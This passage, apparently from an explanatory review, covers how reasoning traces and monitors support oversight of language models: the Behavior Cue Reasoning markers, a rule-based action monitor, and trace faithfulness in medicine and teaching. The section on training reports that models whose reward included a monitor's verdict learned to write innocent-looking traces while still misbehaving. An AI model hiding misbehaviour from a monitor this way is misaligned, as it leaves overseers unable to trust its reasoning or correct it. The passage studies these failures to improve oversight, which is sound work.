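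A monitor's score on tests of this kind is often the geometric mean of the share of real cases it detects and the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that detects 90 percent of real cases but leaves only 40 percent of the others unflagged scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves none of the other cases unflagged.

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model to write a marker showing what it will do next. It writes one marker before giving its current best answer, another before continuing to reason and a third before stopping. To create training examples, they cut off existing reasoning traces after each step and had the model answer immediately. They then inserted these provisional answers into the traces wherever the answer changed.

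After the training, Qwen3-8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 62.5 to 69.2 percent, and a second model, GLM-Z1-9B, also did slightly better. A separate monitor learned to stop the reasoning early, which cut up to half of the wasted text.

The largest safety gain came in a game where the model had to reach objects without stepping on hazards. A rule-based monitor checked every action the model proposed. If the model chose an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the last safe one it had proposed, or no action. This raised the success rate from 46 to 96 percent. In a clinic, a similar monitor could check each drug an agent proposes against the patient's allergies before the agent orders it.

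That result depended on nearly perfect rules, which are much easier to write for a game than for a hospital. A language model used to recognise unsafe actions performed too poorly to be useful, even with the markers. The game's monitor also made the model more cautious, and the model's average reward across all games, including those in which it broke too many safety rules, fell from 4.64 to 3.99. In medicine, the only safe option left might be a drug that does nothing for the patient.

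The method has other drawbacks. Developers have to retrain the model, because prompting alone didn't work. When a monitor inserts a marker, the model doesn't always act on it. On the mathematics problems, inserting a marker to make the model continue reasoning worked only about a third of the time. Cui and colleagues tested only tasks with short answers, and they warn that a platform could use the markers to steer a model without telling its users. Reviewers can also use the markers only to find where the model's answer changed, not to learn why.

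### What training does to a trace as evidence

Models can learn to exploit a checker's score, which matters here because people also use the trace to judge the model. Barez and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which Baker and colleagues made a monitor's verdict on the trace part of the reward. The models learned to write innocent-looking traces while they continued to misbehave. A reviewer could then infer much less from the absence of suspicious sentences than she could before this training.

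One remedy is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward and accept that the model may improve more slowly. Cui and colleagues partly do this. They teach the model to add the markers, but when they train for better oversight, they reward the monitor and leave the model's reasoning alone.

The effect of rewarding only correct answers is less clear. Basu and Chakraborty cite a study in which such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Yet in their own tests, answers depended most on the written steps in models trained this way to reason, such as o4-mini. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason. These studies used different models and measured faithfulness in different ways, so none settles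 the question.

Process supervision faces the same problem, because it rewards the content of steps. FaithMed, for example, rewards a model for appraising its evidence, so when the trained model writes a sentence appraising a source, that sentence is weaker evidence that the appraisal affected the decision. Checks against outside evidence are less affected, because a reviewer can still look for an AFP result in the patient's record, whatever the developer rewarded. A developer should therefore tell a hospital or school which parts of the trace it rewarded, so that reviewers know which parts to give less weight.

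### When the origin of a trace matters

Some researchers hold that a reasoning trace people can check is useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar training cases, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still compare the justification with the patient's findings. A teacher can also check every line of a worked solution without knowing how the model found it. On hard problems, a model may need to write out its steps to reach the answer, in which case the trace is part of how it got there.

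Barez and colleagues argue that an unverified trace can mislead people who rely on it as an explanation. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia partly because the X-ray came from a ward where most patients have it, but its trace includes only the shadow on the lung. The shadow is real, so the trace passes every check. The doctor may reasonably accept the diagnosis for this patient, but she has no warning that the model could miss pneumonia in a patient from another ward. In a sample of 1,000 papers about step-by-step reasoning, Barez and colleagues found that 14 of the 35 on medicine relied on the trace as an account of how the model worked.

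People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, so this standard may seem unfair to AI. Barez and colleagues answer that others can question a person and check official documents, and that training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. They still support using traces for communication and monitoring. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different uses:

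| Use of the trace | Is a checkable trace enough? |
|---|---|
| Finding an invented test result | Yes, if the reviewer has the full record |
| Checking a worked solution before a class sees it | Yes, if the teacher can verify each line |
| Deciding whether to accept one diagnosis | Partly, because the trace may omit evidence against it |
| Finding out whether a student's name affected a grade | No; change the name and grade the work again |
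| Predicting how the model will treat the next patient | No; test it on other cases |
| Telling a student how the AI reached its answer | No; present the trace as one way to solve the problem |

A reviewer can easily shift from one use of a trace to another without meaning to. For example, a doctor who has confirmed every fact in twenty traces may start to trust the model's judgement in general, although she has checked only what it wrote about those twenty patients.
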